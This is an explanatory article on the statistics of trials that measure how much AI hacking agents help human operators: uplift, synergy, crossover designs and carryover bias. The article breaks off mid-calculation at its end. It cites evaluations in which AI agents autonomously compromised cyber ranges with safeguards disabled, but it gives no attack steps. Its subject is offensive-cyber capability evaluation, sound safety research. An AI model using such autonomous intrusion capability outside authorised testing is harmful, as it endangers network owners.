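# Assigning operators to conditions in trials of humans, AI agents and human-agent teams at hacking

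## The three conditions and the two ways of assigning people to them

Trials of AI-assisted hacking measure how well people can break into computer systems with and without help from AI. The tasks come from hacking competitions and from penetration testing, in which a network's owner pays specialists to attack it within an agreed scope and report what they achieved. Researchers use a method from medicine, randomly assigning people to work with or without the AI. In *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) call such experiments human uplift studies and observe that they increasingly inform decisions about AI.

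The operator is the person who attacks. The agent is an AI system that plans and runs attack steps with software tools, and the target is the system, network or program that a participant has to compromise or analyse in one attempt. In a full trial's three conditions, the operator works alone (H, for human), the agent works alone (A), or both work as a team (T). The same letters stand for the mean score in each condition on a first attempt. Suppose a trial has 40 operators, two targets of similar difficulty and a score from 0 to 100 for every attempt, and the results are H = 40, A = 60 and T = 60. The team scored 20 points more than the operators alone but no more than the agent alone, so whether it did well depends on which solo score it is compared with. The reliability of the comparison depends on which people made which attempts, and in what order.

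### What the score counts

Competitions usually score by flags. A flag is a secret string that the designers hide inside a target, where an attacker can read it only after breaking in. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, ran a 24-hour university event with 17 new challenges, each worth 300, 500 or 1,000 points according to difficulty. It is clear whether a team has the flag, but flags don't measure partial progress. An operator who got most of the way in scores zero, the same as one who made almost no progress.

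Attempts at longer attacks can be scored by counting the stages completed. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks whose machines and weaknesses form a chain of steps from first access to final goal. One range has 32 steps and would take human experts about 20 hours, according to The Decoder's article *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. An attempt that stalls at step 20 then scores higher than one that stalls at step 5, though the steps may not be equally hard.

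A real penetration test often has no single goal, so someone has to grade what the tester finds. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, gave 40 people eight hours each to attack identical copies of one network. They split the reports into separate findings and checked each against the evidence. Two experts then graded the findings, from 1 point for information without a demonstrated attack to 8 points for complete control of a machine. A participant's score is the sum of these points, with no fixed maximum.

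### Uplift and synergy

Uplift is what an operator gains from having the agent:

uplift = T − H

Synergy is what the team gains over the better of its two members working alone:

synergy = T − max(H, A)

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) defines both measures the same way but calls uplift "human augmentation". Its reason for using synergy, the stricter measure, is that anyone free to choose would use the human or the AI alone if either did better than the team. Uplift remains the right measure where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. A hacking trial needs to measure uplift if the concern is that AI will turn novices into capable attackers, and synergy if the aim is to learn whether a human still adds anything to an agent, and so whether tests of the agent alone understate the threat.

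Because max(H, A) is never smaller than H, synergy can never exceed uplift. It can fall a long way below it:

| Task and measure | H | A | T | Uplift | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented trial, score out of 100 | 40 | 60 | 60 | +20 | 0 |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews, % correct | 55 | 73 | 69 | +14 | −4 |
| Classifying bird images, % correct | 81 | 73 | 90 | +9 | +9 |
| Penetration test, mean points | 26.75 | 76 | 65.95 | +39.20 | −10.05 |
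| Same penetration test, % reaching internal machines | 15 | 0 | 65 | +50 | +50 |

The hotel and bird figures come from a single experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss. Both tasks used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI of the same accuracy, but the participants were not equally good at both. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task than the AI are also better at judging when to overrule it.

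The last two rows come from the trial by Yu and colleagues. Working alone, the agent collected 22 findings on the outer machines and outscored the average team, but it never got a foothold inside the network, which 13 of the 20 assisted operators did. So the sign of synergy can depend on the measure, even within one trial. However, the agent-alone figures rest on one run, and an agent that reached the internal machines in 95% of its runs would still fail in one run out of twenty. The synergy in both rows is therefore a guess, while the uplift is solid because it compares 20 people on each side.

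Across many fields, the usual pattern is positive uplift and negative synergy. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 experiments and found a Hedges' g of 0.64 for uplift and −0.23 for synergy. Hedges' g is the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. If scores in the invented trial have a standard deviation of 20 points, teams would on average score about 13 points above the human alone and about 5 below the better soloist. Synergy was positive where humans were the better soloists (g = 0.46) and negative where the AI was (g = −0.54).

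In an October 2026 update restricted to generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found similar effects of 0.53 for uplift and −0.35 for synergy. Only 171 of the update's 1,955 results included a measurement of the AI alone, so the synergy estimate comes from a small and perhaps unusual subset.

Hacking studies often lack one of the three conditions too. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) tested ten professionals and several agents on a live university network of about 8,000 machines. The best agent beat nine of the ten professionals, but the study had no team condition, so it didn't measure what a professional could have done with that agent.

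Agents have since become much stronger. On 1 December, the AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest range without human help in every run that finished. GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 of its runs, at a median of 15.4 hours and $168 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*). The conditions favoured the models because the institute had switched off their cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave them more initial access than intended (Thesis9, 2026, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*).

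Even so, a trial designer in late 2026 should expect A to exceed H on many targets, where synergy would be T − A. On a range like this one, no team could show positive synergy in its success rate, because the agent succeeds every time. A trial meant to detect a human contribution needs harder targets or a measure with room for improvement, such as time taken.

### One condition per operator, or both

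Designers can assign people to the human-alone and team conditions in two ways. In a between-subject design, each operator works in only one condition. Of the 40 operators in the invented trial, 20 work alone and 20 work with the agent. Each operator makes one attempt, with half of each group given one target and half the other. Estimated uplift is the difference in results between two groups of different people. Yu and colleagues used this design, as did Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, which had 157 participants.

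Hackers differ widely in skill, so chance assignment of one person can change the result. Among the 20 unassisted people in the trial by Yu and colleagues, the median score was 13 and the top score was 158, the highest in the whole study. That one person earned about 30% of all the points in the human-alone group. If that person had been assigned to the AI group instead, the measured uplift would have been considerably larger. Yu and colleagues guarded against this by pairing people of similar experience and randomly giving the AI to one member of each pair. But experience is an imperfect guide to skill. In Tang and colleagues' competition, eight of the ten highest-scoring individuals had entered two earlier competitions or fewer.

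In a within-subject design, each operator works in more than one condition, so the analyst can compare the same person with and without the agent. An exceptional hacker scores high both times, so subtracting one score from the other removes most of that hacker's advantage over the average. How much it removes depends on the within-person correlation, ρ, which is how closely one operator's scores on two attempts agree after adjusting for the condition, the target and the order. If ρ is near 1, an operator who beats the average by 15 points on one attempt beats it by about 15 on the other. If ρ is near 0, an operator's first score doesn't help predict the second, and subtracting the scores doesn't make the comparison more precise.

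Each of the 40 operators now makes two attempts, one alone and one with the agent. They need two targets, because a person who has broken into a network once knows the way in. An operator's first attempt is in period 1 and the second is in period 2. The order of conditions is called the sequence, which is HT for operators who work alone first and TH for those who work with the agent first. A design that assigns operators to sequences at random is a crossover. The invented trial would put 20 operators in each sequence and, within each sequence, start ten on one target and ten on the other. Every condition then appears equally often in each period and on each target, which statisticians call counterbalancing.

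The same 40 people now yield 80 attempts instead of 40, and each operator serves as his or her own comparison. But by period 2, operators have got used to the tools, the scoring and the time limit, which improves their second attempt whichever condition came first. This change is the practice gain, π, which can be negative if people tire. Carryover, λ, is the further change caused by the particular earlier condition. An operator who has watched an agent map a network may copy its method when working alone the next day, and one who has struggled alone may have a better idea of what to ask the agent for. λ_TH is the carryover from a team attempt to a later solo attempt, and λ_HT is the carryover from a solo attempt to a later team attempt.

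In the invented trial, let π = 5, λ_HT = 2 and λ_TH = 10. Operators in the HT sequence average 40 alone and then 60 + 5 + 2 = 67 with the agent. Those in the TH sequence average 60 with the agent and then 40 + 5 + 10 = 55 alone. The true uplift on a first attempt is 20 points, but the gap is 27 points in the HT sequence and 5 in the TH sequence. Averaging the two gaps does not in general give the true uplift. A between-subject trial has neither problem, because each operator makes only one attempt.

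### Agents restart, people do not

The agent-alone condition needs no operator, so none of this applies to it. Before each run, the researchers can load the same model with the same instructions, an empty memory and a fresh copy of the target. Every run is then a first attempt, with no practice gain or carryover, and the runs differ only by chance. Human operators can't be reset in this way. If agent scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 15 points, 25 runs estimate A with a standard error of 3 points, and 100 runs with a standard error of 1.5. At the median cost that Constantin gives for GPT-6.2 Astra, 100 runs would cost about $17,000, and they could all take place at the same time.

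Each run by an agent still has to start with a clean copy of the target as well as a clean agent. When Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) tested two models on the same challenges in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, one exploited progress that the other had left behind. A is also the average of single runs. Tang and colleagues allowed their agents up to three tries at each challenge, with a larger budget each time, which is a reasonable way to find out what agents can do but gives a higher figure than A. Finally, the agent that works alone has to be the one that the operators used, with the same time limit, as it was for Yu and colleagues. Otherwise T − A mixes the human contribution with the difference between two AI systems.

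Only the human-alone and team conditions, then, have to share the available operators, and only people learn between attempts. Measuring uplift always requires operators in both conditions, but measuring synergy requires them in both only while humans score higher alone than agents do. Once A is clearly above H, the human-alone score drops out of the synergy formula. Researchers who care only about synergy could then give nearly all 40 operators a single team attempt, have a few work alone to confirm that A exceeds H, and take the rest of the comparison from agent runs.

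## What operators carry from one attempt to the next

A second attempt can differ from a first because of the practice gain, π, which follows any earlier attempt, or carryover, λ, which depends on the earlier condition. In a drug trial, doctors can often remove carryover by waiting until the first drug has left the body. Greenwald (1976), in *Within-Subjects Designs*, warns that a gap between treatments helps only if their effects are temporary. Hackers still remember a useful technique after a few days, so a short gap doesn't remove that carryover.

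Practice gain and carryover can appear in the same data. In the brain-imaging study *Making decisions immediately post-stress*, people made decisions after a stressful task and after a control task. One group did the stressful task first, and the other did the control task first. Both groups responded faster in the second block, which is a practice gain. But the group that began with the stressful task was slower at the decisions than the other group, so some of the stress may have carried over. The groups contained different people, so one may also have been slower from the start.

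In a hacking trial, one attempt can affect the next in at least six ways, some of which occur only when the conditions come in a particular order.

### Knowledge of the target

Someone who has broken into a network knows its addresses, its passwords and the weak service they used to get in, and can repeat the attack in minutes. If the second attempt uses the same target, this knowledge raises the score whether operators have the agent in the first attempt or the second, but probably not by the same amount. In the trial by Yu and colleagues, assisted operators got into the internal network far more often than unassisted ones, so those who start with the agent would tend to know more about the target when they return to it. In the logs, a returning operator skips scanning and goes straight to the right machine, or types a password they have not found during that attempt.

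A new target removes most of this knowledge, but some still carries over if the designers built both targets from one template, with the same naming scheme, hiding places for flags and kind of mistake to exploit. *Challenges and Solutions in Using Virtual Testbeds to Study Hacker Cognitive Constraints* (Guarino, Kelle and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in five studies in which hackers went through each trial twice. The researchers used language models to fill each simulated network with its own realistic files, so that participants would not recognise material from the first round. Even an operator who remembers nothing can regain the same knowledge from files left on a target or notes left in the agent's memory.

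### Familiarity with the range and its tools

First attempts include much work that has little to do with hacking. The operator has to connect to the range, find out which tools work, learn how to submit a flag or a finding, and judge how much is possible in the time. All of this is easier the second time, whichever condition comes first, so it contributes mainly to the practice gain. In the logs, second attempts would have less time between the start and the first useful command, fewer commands that fail because of typing or configuration errors, and fewer submissions in the wrong format.

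The gain from practice can be small and brief. *Stable, flexible, common, and distinct behaviors support rule-based and information-integration category learning* had people learn two sorting tasks in sessions at least a week apart. In its first experiment, early accuracy on each task was higher when that task came second, by about 4% for one and 6% for the other. The advantage disappeared after roughly 100 trials, and a second experiment found no significant difference. A hacking range takes much longer to learn than a sorting task, so its practice gain probably lasts longer, but operators could make part of that gain in a warm-up exercise before the first attempt.

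A change in scores between attempts can come from a change of target rather than from practice. *Using the SOCIO Chatbot for UML Modelling* (Ren, Castro and colleagues, 2024) reports a crossover in which 44 teams of students drew software diagrams, once with a chatbot and once with an ordinary web tool. The accuracy of the diagrams changed markedly from the first period to the second. But every team drew a diagram for a shop first and one for a school second, so the change could have come from practice, a difference in difficulty between the tasks, or both. Accuracy did not differ significantly between teams that used the chatbot first and teams that used the web tool first, which gives no sign of unequal carryover, although 44 teams are few for detecting it.

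Operators may also learn less about the tools when an agent does the work. Tang and colleagues recorded how competitors used a chat assistant that suggested commands for them to run. The median time between a suggestion and the competitor's message reporting the output was 23 seconds, and competitors rejected fewer than 1% of the suggestions. The designer of the challenges, who reviewed some of the logs, thought these competitors had become an interface between the AI and the computer. Current agents run commands themselves, so an operator may finish an assisted attempt without typing any. Missing this hands-on practice creates a carryover effect, because the operator's later solo score is lower than it would have been after an unassisted first attempt.

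### Techniques learned from the agent

An operator who watches an agent sees which weaknesses it checks first, which tools it chooses and what it does when an attack fails. Some of this will be new even to experienced operators. In the TH sequence, what they learn can raise their later solo score, which adds to λ_TH. Operators in the HT sequence can learn just as much, but they have already finished their solo attempt.

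How much people learn depends on what they ask. In the competition that Tang and colleagues studied, one participant had no experience in any of the hacking categories. This person kept asking the AI assistant for explanations and used the answers to set it new tasks, rather than handing over whole challenges, and finished with the second-highest score among the participants without experience. Because this person had the assistant throughout, the result doesn't show what they could have done alone. Others repeatedly pasted in the same challenge, hoping for a better answer, which rarely worked and probably taught them little.

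The clearest sign of carryover in the logs is an operator copying the agent. For example, the operator might run a solo command with the same unusual options that the agent used the day before, or work through the same checks in the same order. Analysts should compare this with other operators' first solo attempts on the same target, because a command that many operators use isn't evidence of copying. They should also look for scripts that the agent wrote and the operator kept. Using one in a solo attempt is closer to having the agent's help again than to having learned from it.

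### Prompting habits and trust

Working with an agent takes skill too. In Tang and colleagues' study, competitors with more AI experience used deliberate prompting strategies about 66% of the time and succeeded in 62% of their tasks, compared with 23% and 27% for those with less experience. These groups were not randomized, so part of the gap may come from general ability, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a person's fifth attempt with an agent could go much better than their first.

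Operators' trust in AI also changes, and it can fall. After the competition, participants expected AI to solve fewer challenges than they had before it, and only 44% still planned to use it for security work. Lower trust helps operators who had been accepting bad advice, but it does harm if they start to overrule an agent that hacks better than they do. What people say about trust doesn't reliably predict what they do. Most of the competitors, for example, had said before the event that they preferred to understand commands before running them. It would be better to measure how long operators take to approve the agent's proposals, how often they reject them, and whether the rejected proposals would have worked.

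An operator's habits of prompting and trusting the agent have almost no chance to affect the scores in a crossover with one solo and one team attempt. Operators in the TH sequence (team first) learn to use the agent but then work without it, while those in the HT sequence (solo first) don't use it until their last attempt. These habits become important when each operator makes several team attempts, and they would then usually raise the scores on the later ones.

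A solo attempt can still improve the instructions that an operator gives in a later team attempt. Tang and colleagues found that the strongest teams told the assistant what they suspected and passed on the relevant output, such as an apparently deliberate delay in a server's replies. An operator who has already struggled alone with a similar target may be better able to do this, which would make λ_HT positive. λ_HT would be negative if the operator came away attached to a bad idea and the agent then spent hours on it. In either case, the logs would contain a more detailed opening instruction and more attempts to steer the agent.

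### Reduced effort, fatigue and boredom

Operators may be less willing to work once the agent is taken away. They have to do by hand the scanning and note-taking that the agent did earlier, and may give up sooner, which would lower the later solo score in the TH sequence. The signs are long pauses, fewer different lines of attack and a session that ends well before the time limit. A loss of skill would look similar, but a few hours with an agent are unlikely to make an experienced hacker forget how to hack. Over a trial lasting days, assisted operators are more likely to miss some practice than to lose an ability they had.

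People who experience several treatments, as operators in a crossover do, also notice the differences, guess what the experiment is about and respond to the guess. Greenwald calls this sensitization. An operator who has lost the agent might try less hard, or might try harder to prove that humans are still good at hacking. Experimenters can't hide the removal of an agent, whereas they could change room lighting too gradually for anyone to notice, as Greenwald suggests.

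Fatigue and boredom can follow any attempt. Research Methods in Psychology's *Glossary* includes boredom among the negative parts of practice effects and familiarity among the positive ones. Ren and colleagues limited each of their two sessions to 30 minutes to avoid tiring people, but the penetration test by Yu and colleagues took eight hours, too long to repeat the same day. Tired operators type more slowly, repeat commands that have already failed and do worse as the session goes on. This decline helps to distinguish fatigue from low motivation, which should be visible from the start.

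The statistics lesson *The Problem of Carryover Effects* predicts that practice, tiredness and boredom will affect both orders about equally in an experiment on naming colours and reading colour names. That is reasonable for two short, similar tasks. But eight hours of solo hacking may well be more tiring than eight hours of supervising an agent, in which case the extra fatigue after the solo attempt lowers λ_HT.

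### Studies of unaided work after AI use

The sign of λ_TH depends on whether techniques learned from the agent outweigh missed practice and reduced effort. Direct evidence from hacking is very limited. Schachner and Wachter (2026), in *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, followed one computer science student for almost a year. She had about six years of experience in running and engineering IT systems but none in hacking competitions. Using an agent framework, she practised on challenges from one competition and then solved four of the five challenges set for her from another. She was often slow. One beginner's challenge took her seven hours, while the people who answered a survey about it took 1.8 hours on average.

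Afterwards she reported that she could do beginner-level tasks without the agent. This would be positive carryover, but nobody tested whether she could. She was also one of the study's two authors, and she would probably have learned something from a year of practice by any method. When the agent could not use a debugging tool properly, she had to work out a memory offset by hand, so some of what she learned may have come from the agent's failures.

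Other fields have stronger experiments. In *Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues had nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students practise mathematics with a chatbot similar to ChatGPT, with a version that gave hints designed by teachers, or with no AI. During practice, the ordinary chatbot raised scores by 48% and the hint-giving version by 127%. In a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than the group that had practised without AI, while those who had used the hint-giving version did about as well as that group.

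Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found a similar loss among programmers. They randomly assigned 52 people to learn an unfamiliar software library with or without an AI assistant. On a quiz taken without AI, the assisted group averaged 50% and the unassisted group 67%. The assistant also saved hardly any time. However, people who asked it for explanations tended to score better than those who let it write the code.

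Motivation can fall even if performance doesn't. Wu and colleagues ran four online experiments with 3,562 people on writing and idea-generation tasks (*Human-Generative AI Collaboration Enhances Task Performance but Undermines Human's Intrinsic Motivation*, 2025). People did better work with AI, but the improvement did not carry over to a different task they then did alone. Those who moved from AI to solo work felt more in control, but also more bored and less interested in the task. If this happens to hackers, it would matter more in an eight-hour attempt than in a short writing task, because a long attempt depends more on persistence.

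In *Learning Not Cheating* (2025), Lira and colleagues had people practise writing cover letters with or without an AI tool. Those who practised with it put in less effort but improved more on an unaided writing test a day later. In a second experiment, people who only saw a letter written by AI did as well as those who had used the tool. Good examples were apparently enough, which gives some support to the idea that operators can learn by watching an agent.

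Only the single-student study involved hacking, and the studies' results point in different directions. The studies also differ in what the AI did, how much the participants already knew and whether the test resembled the practice. A designer therefore can't assume the sign of λ_TH.

Bastani and colleagues, like Shen and Tamkin, compared people who had practised with AI to people who had practised without it, so their negative results show that AI can reduce what people learn, but not that it leaves them worse than they were before. Suppose that operators score 40 on a first solo attempt, 50 on a solo attempt after another solo attempt, and 45 on a solo attempt after a team attempt. A comparison of the two later scores would show that AI had lowered the score by 10%, even though operators who had worked with the agent scored 5 points above a first attempt. In a crossover that compares only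 HT with TH, nobody makes two solo attempts, so the solo scores in period 2 would look too high relative to first attempts, rather than too low.

### Asymmetric transfer

Transfer is asymmetric when going from solo to team work changes the later score by a different amount than going from team to solo work. Poulton and Freeman warned psychologists about this in 1966, in *Unwanted Asymmetrical Transfer Effects with Balanced Experimental Designs*. *Carryover Effects*, another statistics lesson, gives a small example. Performance in one condition is 8 when it comes first and 10 when it comes second, a gain of 2 points. In the other condition it is 5 when first and 15 when second, a gain of 10 points, so the condition that does worse on first attempts does better on second attempts.

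The invented trial with 40 operators has the same feature. Its practice gain and carryover could come from the following combination of routes, in points:

| Route | Team attempt after solo (HT) | Solo attempt after team (TH) |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity with the range | +8 | +8 |
| Fatigue and boredom | −3 | −3 |
| **Practice gain, π** | **+5** | **+5** |
| Better instructions to the agent | +2 | 0 |
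| Techniques learned from the agent | 0 | +15 |
| Missed practice with the tools | 0 | −2 |
| Reduced effort | 0 | −3 |
| **Carryover, λ** | **+2** | **+10** |
| **Total change** | **+7** | **+15** |

Transfer is equal only if the carryover in the two columns matches. This is possible, but there is no reason to expect it, because λ_HT and λ_TH mostly arise through different routes. The carryover is also sensitive to the assumptions. If operators learned only 3 points' worth of techniques from the agent, λ_TH would be −2 instead of +10.

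The same lesson can help more in one condition than in the other. Greenwald points out that a treatment's effect may vary with the level of practice. Knowing where to find the tools on the range might add 8 points to a solo attempt but only 3 to a team attempt, because the agent would have found them anyway. Transfer would then be asymmetric even though operators learned the same thing in both sequences. This is one reason Greenwald calls counterbalancing only a partial remedy.

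Another cause is using a strategy where it no longer fits. *Can Adults Accurately Judge Child Weight Status?* defines asymmetric transfer this way, and its study avoided the problem by giving each condition to a separate group. The risk is greatest when the conditions call for different strategies, as solo and assisted hacking do. On the beginner's challenge that took her seven hours, the student in Schachner and Wachter's study made 19 short attempts at a solution, while the competitors averaged about four. Trying many ideas quickly makes sense when an agent does most of the work, but an operator who kept doing this when working alone could run out of time.

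The two effects can have opposite signs. *Physiologic Adaptation to Macronutrient Change Distorts Findings from Short Dietary Trials* reanalysed a crossover trial that compared a low-carbohydrate diet with a low-fat one. People ate 1,164 more calories a day on the low-carbohydrate diet when it came second than when it came first, but 924 fewer a day on the low-fat diet when it came second. These order effects were much larger than the difference between the diets. A hacking trial could show a similar pattern if a solo attempt improved people's instructions to the agent and an assisted attempt left them unwilling to work alone.

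How much carries over also depends on what operators did before the trial. A person who uses agents every day has probably already learned techniques from them and formed habits with them, so one more session may change little. In the survey by Schachner and Wachter, 31% of 29 competitors had never used AI for penetration testing and only 10% had used it as an autonomous agent. Those competitors had entered the previous year's contest, and agents have improved a lot since. Carryover is likely to differ between daily users and newcomers, so researchers who recruit both should ask about past use before the first attempt.

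## How carryover distorts estimated uplift and synergy

The usual analysis of a crossover averages first and second attempts, so anything that changes second attempts changes the result. Carryover affects estimates of uplift and synergy differently, so a single trial can understate uplift and overstate synergy. When equal numbers of operators follow each sequence, the effect of practice cancels out of the estimated uplift but remains in the team's margin over the agent.

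### From four means to two formulas

Koner (2024), in *Statistical Methods for Crossover Trials*, reviews the model that statisticians normally use. Each score is a sum of an overall average, an effect of the period, an effect of the current condition, a carryover effect from the previous condition, the operator's own ability and random error. Random assignment gives both sequences the same expected ability, so the expected scores are:

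| Sequence | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| HT (solo first) | H | T + π + λ_HT |
| TH (team first) | T | H + π + λ_TH |

The derivation below is original and based on this model. Its uplift formula agrees with published ones, and its synergy formulas extend the model to an agent that restarts before every run.

Half of the team attempts are first attempts, with mean T, and half are second attempts, with mean T + π + λ_HT. Averaging the two gives

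average team score = T + (π + λ_HT)/2

The solo attempts split in the same way:

average solo score = H + (π + λ_TH)/2

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

estimated uplift = (T − H) + (λ_HT − λ_TH)/2

Both averages contain π/2, so practice disappears and only half the difference in carryover remains. The agent's mean, A, contains no practice at all, so subtracting it from the team average leaves

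estimated margin over the agent = (T − A) + (π + λ_HT)/2

Shi and Ye (2023), in *Behavioral Carry-Over Effect and Power Consideration in Crossover Trials*, explain the cancellation one sequence at a time. In the HT sequence, the team attempt comes second, so practice makes the team look π points better than it should. In the TH sequence, the solo attempt comes second, so practice makes the team look π points worse. These errors cancel when the analyst averages the two sequences. They don't cancel in the comparison with the agent alone, because the agent never makes a second attempt and counterbalancing spreads practice evenly only over the conditions that operators work in.

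Carryover doesn't have to be zero for estimated uplift to be correct. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, reach the same formula and stress that the average carryover only has to be equal in the two sequences. If a solo attempt adds 6 points to a later team attempt and a team attempt adds 6 to a later solo attempt, estimated uplift is correct, but the estimated margin over the agent is still too high by (π + 6)/2.

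Neither formula changes if an effect shared by both sequences is counted as carryover instead of practice. For example, moving 3 points from π to both λ_HT and λ_TH leaves λ_HT − λ_TH and π + λ_HT unchanged. The two λ terms also include any difference in how much the agent helps on first and second attempts. As Koner notes, a crossover with only two sequences can't separate such a difference from carryover.

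List (2025), in *The Experimentalist Looks Within*, names three assumptions that within-subject experiments require beyond those of between-subject experiments. Two of them are temporal stability, which means that scores don't change only because time has passed, and causal transience, which means that a treatment's effect doesn't last into the next period. A counterbalanced trial can estimate uplift without temporal stability because π cancels. Estimating the margin over the agent does require temporal stability, unless practice and carryover happen to offset each other.

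List's remaining assumption is a balanced panel, in which everyone stays to the end. People drop out of long trials, and the cancellation requires equal weight on the two sequences. Suppose true uplift is 20, π = 10 and there is no carryover, so the gap between team and solo scores is 30 in the HT sequence and 10 in the TH sequence. If 25 operators finish HT and 15 finish TH, averaging over all 40 people gives an uplift of 22.5, while averaging the two sequence means gives the true value of 20. Liu and Zhang made one sequence of a real survey experiment twice as large as the other by duplicating its participants. This changed the estimate from a simple paired comparison by about 3% and left the equally weighted estimate unchanged. Equal weighting doesn't help if the people who leave one sequence are weaker hackers than those who leave the other.

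### A worked example

Let H = 40, T = 60 and A = 55. Any first attempt raises an operator's score on the second by 10 points (π = 10). A solo attempt adds nothing further to a later team attempt (λ_HT = 0), but operators in a team attempt learn techniques by watching the agent, which adds another 12 points to a later solo attempt (λ_TH = 12).

| Sequence | First attempt | Second attempt | Team minus solo |
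|---|---|---|---|
| HT | 40 alone | 60 + 10 + 0 = 70 with the agent | +30 |
| TH | 60 with the agent | 40 + 10 + 12 = 62 alone | −2 |

The solo attempts average (40 + 62)/2 = 51, and the team attempts average (60 + 70)/2 = 65. Estimated uplift is therefore 14, but the true figure for first attempts is 20. The 6-point shortfall is half of λ_TH. Operators who worked with the agent first learned from it and then did better alone, which makes the agent look less useful than it was. Li, Yu and colleagues (2015), in *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis*, describe the same problem in medical trials. If some of a drug's effect lasts into the placebo period, the placebo appears to work and the drug's estimated benefit shrinks.

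Carryover has the opposite effect on estimated synergy, which it raises. The agent scores higher alone than the operators do, so estimated synergy is the team's score minus the agent's, 65 − 55 = 10, twice the true value of 5. The extra 5 points are half the practice gain, and they come entirely from the operators who worked with the agent on their second attempt.

With a somewhat stronger agent, the estimate has the wrong sign. If A = 63, adding a human to the agent lowers performance by 3 points on a first attempt, but the crossover gives 65 − 63 = +2, and a reader would conclude that humans still contribute something.

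Shi and Ye point out that carryover which shrinks an estimated effect is less dangerous in one respect, because a one-sided test for a benefit won't produce more false positives, though it will miss more real effects. In this example, practice makes errors about uplift conservative but makes false claims of synergy more likely. A designer who accepted a crossover because they expected any error to be conservative would therefore be wrong about synergy.

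Carryover can also exaggerate uplift. Suppose operators who lose the agent put in less effort, so that λ_TH is −8. The later solo score falls to 42, the solo average falls to 41, and estimated uplift rises to 24. Shi and Ye discuss a similar possibility in an HIV-prevention trial among young women. Participants who began with a vaginal ring, replaced once a month, might have found the switch to daily pills burdensome and taken them less reliably. Estimated synergy in the hacking trial stays at 10 because λ_TH doesn't appear in the margin over the agent, so eliminating everything that operators learn from the agent would correct the estimate of uplift without changing the estimate of synergy.

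Liu and Zhang calculated the carryover gap (λ_HT − λ_TH) for eight social-science papers with significant effects. The absolute gap averaged 35% of the estimated effect, which implies a bias of about 18%. The true gaps are probably smaller, because sampling error inflates an average of absolute values. In five of the eight papers, averaging both periods made the effect look smaller than it was on first exposure. The invented trial's gap is far above the 35% average, at 12 points against an estimated uplift of 14. But spending hours with a hacking agent teaches people much more than answering a survey question, so the survey results are a weak guide to how large the gap could be in a hacking trial.

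Carryover can't easily reverse the sign of estimated uplift, because true uplift is usually large. If true uplift is 20 points, λ_TH would have to exceed λ_HT by more than 40 points to reverse it. Synergy tends to be closer to zero, so its sign is easier to reverse. If scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, Vaccaro and colleagues' pooled estimate for generative AI corresponds to a synergy of −7 points, or −4 without eight outlying experiments. A practice gain of 10 points adds 5 to estimated synergy, which would turn −4 into +1.

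### Giving everyone the same order

Some designers might prefer to have all operators work alone first, so that nobody can copy the agent's techniques in a solo attempt. This removes λ_TH from the trial but brings back the whole practice gain:

estimated uplift = (T − H) + π + λ_HT

estimated margin over the agent = (T − A) + π + λ_HT

In the example, solo attempts average 40 and team attempts average 70. Estimated uplift is 30 instead of 20, and estimated synergy is 15 instead of 5. The 10-point error in synergy is twice the error in the counterbalanced trial, because every team attempt now benefits from practice.

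If everyone works with the agent first, the team average of 60 is accurate, and so is the margin over the agent. But the operators' solo average of 62 is badly inflated, so estimated uplift is −2, as if the agent had made operators worse. An analyst who measures synergy against the better of the two solo averages would subtract 62 instead of 55 and also get −2.

The results of each choice, with both versions of the agent, are:

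| Attempts in the analysis | Solo average | Team average | Uplift | Synergy if A = 55 | Synergy if A = 63 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True first-attempt values | 40 | 60 | 20 | 5 | −3 |
| Both orders, all attempts | 51 | 65 | 14 | 10 | 2 |
| Everyone alone first | 40 | 70 | 30 | 15 | 7 |
| Everyone with the agent first | 62 | 60 | −2 | −2 | −3 |
| Both orders, first attempts only | 40 | 60 | 20 | 5 | −3 |

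A fixed order of conditions may have inflated estimates in the wider literature. In their 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found an average uplift of 0.74 standard deviations in within-subject experiments and 0.52 in between-subject ones, a statistically significant difference. Synergy was also slightly less negative in the within-subject experiments, at −0.17 against −0.29, but that difference was not significant. Testing people alone first would raise both measures in within-subject experiments, but differences in tasks and participants could also explain the results. Vaccaro and colleagues did not include the order of conditions among the experimental features they compared. Their results don't support the general conclusion, which the worked example might suggest, that within-subject experiments understate uplift.

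### Comparing the agent with first attempts only

The simplest fix is to leave second attempts out of the comparison with the agent. The 20 operators in the TH sequence make their team attempts in period 1, before any practice or carryover. Their mean is T, so T − A needs no correction. In the example it is 60 − 55 = 5, or −3 against the stronger agent. Comparing the first attempts of the two sequences, as if the trial had been between-subject, also gives an unbiased estimate of uplift.

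The price is precision. Suppose that team scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and that 100 runs estimate the agent's mean with a standard error of 1.5. With all 40 team attempts, the standard error of the margin over the agent is

√(20²/40 + 1.5²) = 3.5 points

With the 20 first attempts it is

√(20²/20 + 1.5²) = 4.7 points

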